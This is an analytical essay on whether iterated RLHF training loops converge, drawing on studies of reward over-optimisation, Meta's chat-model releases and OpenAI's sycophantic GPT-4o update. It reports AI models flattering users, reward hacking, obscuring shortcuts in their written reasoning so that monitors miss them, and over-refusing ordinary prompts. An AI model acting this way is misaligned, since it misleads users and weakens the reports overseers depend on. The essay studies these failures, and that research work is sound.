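NPO's sixteen overrides are too few to show a trend, but other feedback loops collect far more data. In 2022 Anthropic retrained its assistant on new comparisons roughly every week, and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, with new preference labels in each. Developers repeat the cycle because the models improve. This is good evidence that the first few rounds help, but it doesn't show whether the loop converges.

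A flattening score curve is weak evidence of convergence. Suppose four rounds of training raise a model's score by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If every later gain is half the one before, the total gain approaches 16 points. If the gain in round t is instead 8/t, the first four gains are 8, 4, 2.7 and 2, and the total grows without limit even though the gains keep shrinking. After four rounds the totals are 15 and 16.7, so a measurement error of a point or two would hide the difference.

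### Over-optimisation from one round to the next

When developers train a policy against a fixed reward model, the predicted scores nearly always keep rising. Human ratings of the answers improve at first, then often fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation. New rounds of labels should reduce it, because people then judge the answers that the reward model overrated.

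Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much new labels help over four rounds. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers, about a hundred times the size of the reward models they trained on its labels. They could therefore score any answer with the same model that produced the labels, which a real project can't do. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every design with eight random seeds.

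After one round, over-optimisation was severe. Once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, the judge's average score for the policy fell below zero. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02.

The best design trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original model each round. By the fourth round, its scores stayed positive even at large divergences, and the gap between predicted and actual scores had narrowed. Gains flattened after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

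Pooling the data could produce some of that flattening. New labels make up half of the pool in round two, a third in round three and a quarter in round four, so each batch changes the reward model less. A loop can therefore slow down before it reaches its best point, like the score whose steps shrank too quickly. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though, because gains also flattened in most of the other designs.

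When training continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy without the variety it needed to find better answers. The theory of repeated preference optimisation predicts a similar collapse when the reference policy follows the current one.

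A compromise method started each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy. It improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. This is about as close as any published experiment comes to testing contraction. If training were a contraction, bad runs would move back towards the good ones wherever they started, and that did not happen over these four rounds. Restarting avoids the problem because earlier rounds then affect the policy only through the data.

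Anthropic's weekly training restarted the policy in this way, and Meta's social chat models, described below, also start each version from the same Llama checkpoint. Some of these loops' stability may therefore come from the restart rather than the update rule.

### Updating after every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind.

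- Offline training collects all its labels on the starting model's answers, then fits a reward model and trains the policy once.
- Periodic training stops every 25,600 labels, retrains both models from their starting points on everything so far, and collects the next labels on the new policy's answers. With 200,000 labels, that makes about eight rounds.
- Online training adjusts both models after every batch of 64 labels.
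- Online training with exploration also chooses what to ask. For each prompt it samples 16 answers and requests a label on the pair about which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, or about 310 updates, the exploring version matched the performance of offline training with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training also did much better than offline training. This supports the theoretical claim that coverage matters, because the methods differ mainly in which answers they get labels for. However, the researchers developed each method by trial and error, so part of the gap may reflect tuning.

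The labels were simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both answers, and the program then picked one at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The Bradley–Terry assumption therefore held exactly, the noise was independent, and the scoring never changed. The same simulator computed the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. If its scores differ systematically from human preferences, that error affects both the training and the test.

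Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. They get this figure by fitting the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate w after n labels, with a and b as fitted constants. For any positive b, this curve approaches 100%, so the projection assumes the limit that a convergence proof would have to establish. For offline training, it also extends the curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold saving is a measurement, whereas the thousandfold one is a forecast.

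The most interesting finding about stability is that earlier online algorithms would improve for a number of batches and then "tank", in the researchers' word. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the decline. If label noise alone were responsible, smaller steps would have permanently lowered the noise floor. The delay looks more like the effect of an unstable direction, in which each update amplifies existing errors. Halving the step size then doubles the number of updates it takes for an error to double, but the error still grows.

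Their remedy, the "affirmative nudge", adds a small constant to every training signal. Suppose the reward model gives the better of two answers a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for that answer and −0.2 for the other. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces good answers more strongly than it discourages bad ones.

This constant would not change the expected gradient if the answers were plain samples from the policy. Here it can, because the program samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step and often trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The convergence theorems for online training assume gradients that are correct on average, so they don't explain why the nudge works. They also mostly concern a single policy, and Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results from any method without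 a separate reward model.

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, a program checked every plan. The number of solved tasks rose substantially over the first three generations and more slowly after that. It still fluctuated slightly despite the perfect labels, because the model samples its answers at random. The later models learned more than formatting: in a block-stacking domain, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. However, the test used the same 1,000 tasks per domain that supplied the training data, so the result shows that the loop improved on its own objective and is weaker evidence about new tasks.

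### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

Meta's CharacterFlywheel has a much longer record, with real users. Nie and colleagues built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. They tested each release for seven days by giving one random group of users the new version and another the current version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. They measured breadth (how regularly people engaged) and depth (how much they engaged when they did).

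Seven of the eight releases raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Because Meta assigned users at random, this is strong evidence that the releases themselves increased engagement. The measures are also fairly separate from the reward, which came mainly from trained annotators' preferences, although predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped to select training examples.

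If anything, the results are evidence against convergence. Near a fixed point, each new version would be almost indistinguishable from the last, but the largest gain in breadth came from version 14 of 15. The product was also changing. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, and version 10 sent images unprompted. Nie and colleagues note that model updates explain only part of the overall growth in engagement.

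A training loop can diverge even when every release is successful. In the earlier answer-length loop with a sensitivity of 1.2, users always ask for longer answers than they get, so each release beats the one before and the answers grow without limit. A one-week test shows how people who have adapted to the old model respond to the new one, before they have had much time to adapt to it.

Comparisons with the previous version can also mislead because preferences can form a cycle. In the three-answer cycle with 90% majorities, each late version beats its predecessor almost 90% of the time, yet after three releases the policy is back where it started. Comparing each version with the same opponent avoids this problem. Before launch, annotators preferred Meta's version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. This increase is better evidence of progress than the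 narrow wins over each previous version, which ranged from 50.2% to 52.5%.

#### The release that failed

On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored Version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful releases. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the reward model, and they now aim to keep the win rate on user-traffic prompts below 65%.

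Over-optimisation is a plausible explanation, but the 65% threshold is based on one failure. The later versions also had revised annotation guidelines and a different mix of data, partly to reduce a surge in emoji. That surge began in version 11, which still raised depth by 18.2%, so emoji alone can't explain why version 12 failed. Because the three changes were made together, the recovery doesn't show which of them mattered.

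The reward models' accuracy suggests why over-optimisation is a constant risk. The table shows how often four successive models predicted annotators' choices in live conversations.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
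| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The reward models did little better than chance on batches they had not trained on. The two-timescale argument assumes that the reward model stays close to its best fit as the policy changes. In this case, a reward model that was accurate on one month's conversations could be nearly useless on the next month's. Each batch also contained new prompts, so changes in the policy may explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

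#### What the loop shows about label noise

Nie and colleagues directly tested the theory that random labeling errors leave the order of two answers intact. Three annotators judged each pair of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on different subsets of the labels. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted the unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time. A model trained only on unanimous pairs did no better, at 70.9%, which agrees with the theory.

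The same experiment shows how noise can hide progress. Training raised accuracy by about four percentage points on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but by only about one point when the test used a single random label per pair. A developer with only single labels might have concluded that training had achieved almost nothing. Testing only on unanimous pairs filters out slips and differences in taste, but not mistakes that all three annotators share.

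#### Corrections from outside the loop

Nie and colleagues call the process "fundamentally stable and convergent" because bad trends reversed within a few versions. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts, for example, peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and settled at around 20% by version 15. But the team did much of the correcting by changing the data, the guidelines or the filters when a measure got worse, much as Cursor's developers changed the reward when their coding agent stopped editing. None of the theorems covers a loop whose developers revise the objective after a bad release. The record is good evidence that an attentive team can keep such a loop useful, but it doesn't show that the update rule would be stable on its own.

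### Ratings that rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the model changes over time.

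On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

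For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal but 0.6 points above it on user ratings. With equal weights, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind, and doubling the weight on user ratings puts it 0.2 points ahead. If β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, this raises the optimal share of flattering answers from 31% to 60%. Training can converge under either weighting, but the new weights change the policy it converges to.

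OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The user test could hardly have caught the flattery, since thumbs-up ratings were both a training signal and one of the test's measures. If users gave a thumbs-up to 62% of rated answers from the flattering version and 60% from the old one, with 100,000 ratings for each, the difference would be about nine standard errors. The test would clearly show that users rate the new version higher, but collecting more ratings would not reveal that flattery is the reason. Nie and colleagues at Meta found a similar bias in their own data. Users tended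 to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common, so the researchers decided not to train directly on predicted ratings.

OpenAI made one update and then reversed it, so the episode isn't evidence about convergence. It is relevant to the premise that labels reflect what people want. It is also weaker evidence about user ratings than people often assume, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Testing three changes separately covers only three of the eight possible combinations, so if the harm came from an interaction between changes, separate tests would have missed it.

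### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning, based on a small run that was not part of any production model.

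During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number also grew by 26%. Its written reasoning would then have omitted 11 of 100 shortcuts at the start and 46 of 126 at the end, so the number it included would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would show a 10% improvement even though the actual number of shortcuts had risen by 26%. The 61% figure is larger because it counts words rather than shortcuts, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts.

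This case is small, but unlike the large deployments, it has a useful comparison. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Direct pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although two runs can't rule out chance. Proofs about a policy and its monitor depend on a premise that is easy to overlook, that the relation between what the monitor reads and what the policy does is stable. Here, training changed that relation.

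A KL penalty may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open-source models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This may be because the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages the trained model from mentioning it. Other kinds of misbehaviour were more common without the penalty, so this result doesn't show that it is harmful overall. But many convergence theorems depend on the penalty, and a policy can stay close to the reference model in most of its text while departing from it in the part that matters.

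### Why deployment data rarely decide

The table compares the main cases by their feedback and by what each result was measured against.

| Case | Source of feedback | Length | Comparison | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Larger reward model | 4 rounds | Other designs of the same loop | Reward model and policy improve together |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated Bradley–Terry choices | Hundreds of small updates | Offline and periodic training | Good coverage, stable joint updates |
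| *Iterative Deployment* | Exact checking program | 5 generations | Starting model on the same tasks | Labels without errors |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators, some user behaviour | 15 versions, 8 public releases | Mostly the previous version | Reward model stays accurate as the policy moves |
| OpenAI | Several signals, including user ratings | 1 update | Previous version, small user test | Labels reflect what people want |
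| Google | Training signal that acted on the reasoning | 1 training run | Similar run with the reasoning hidden | Monitor's evidence keeps its meaning |

The cleanest comparisons come from simulated or automatic feedback, where the assumptions about human judgement hold by construction. Comparisons from loops with real users are weaker, and more data would not fix this. Developers change the data, the model and the objective together because they are trying to improve a product, not run an experiment. Control groups are also affected by the loop, since their users talk to a model from an earlier round that has already shaped what they expect. A randomized test between two versions can therefore show the effect of one release, but not the effect of the loop over a year.

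Smaller experiments inside a large project can separate causes by changing one thing at a time. This made two results from Nie and colleagues far easier to interpret than the project's history of releases. In one experiment, they trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from older versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth. In the other, they hid all emoji from the reward model, yet the policy's average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per answer over 120 training steps. Because the reward model could not have rewarded emoji directly, they attributed the rise to the policy's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages.

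Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as flattery, more common. Using it on a deployed loop would presumably require access to the training run, because usage data alone don't separate those pressures.

Developers could also test the convergence premises. To test for contraction, they could start two copies of a loop from different policies, have the same pool of judges label both copies' outputs, and measure the distance between the copies after every round. Distances of 1, 0.6 and 0.36 would suggest a contraction with a factor of 0.6. A growing distance would rule out a contraction in that measure, though each copy might still converge. The test requires running two loops instead of one, but nobody needs to know the best policy.

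Testing for progress requires a frozen version of the model as a baseline. Judges whose labels never enter training could compare each later release with this baseline on the same prompts. Some prompts should also have checkable outcomes, in case the judges share the users' misconceptions.

Developers can partly measure even a model's influence on its users. A developer could randomly assign users to two groups, give one group answers of about 100 words and the other answers of about 200 words for three months, then ask both what length they would like. If the second group asks for 30 more words on average, the sensitivity to length is 0.3. With a thousand people in each group and a standard deviation of 100 words in their requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 words. This experiment would cover only one feature of the answers, but it would show whether that part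 of the loop is closer to the version that settled at 200 words or the one that never stopped growing.
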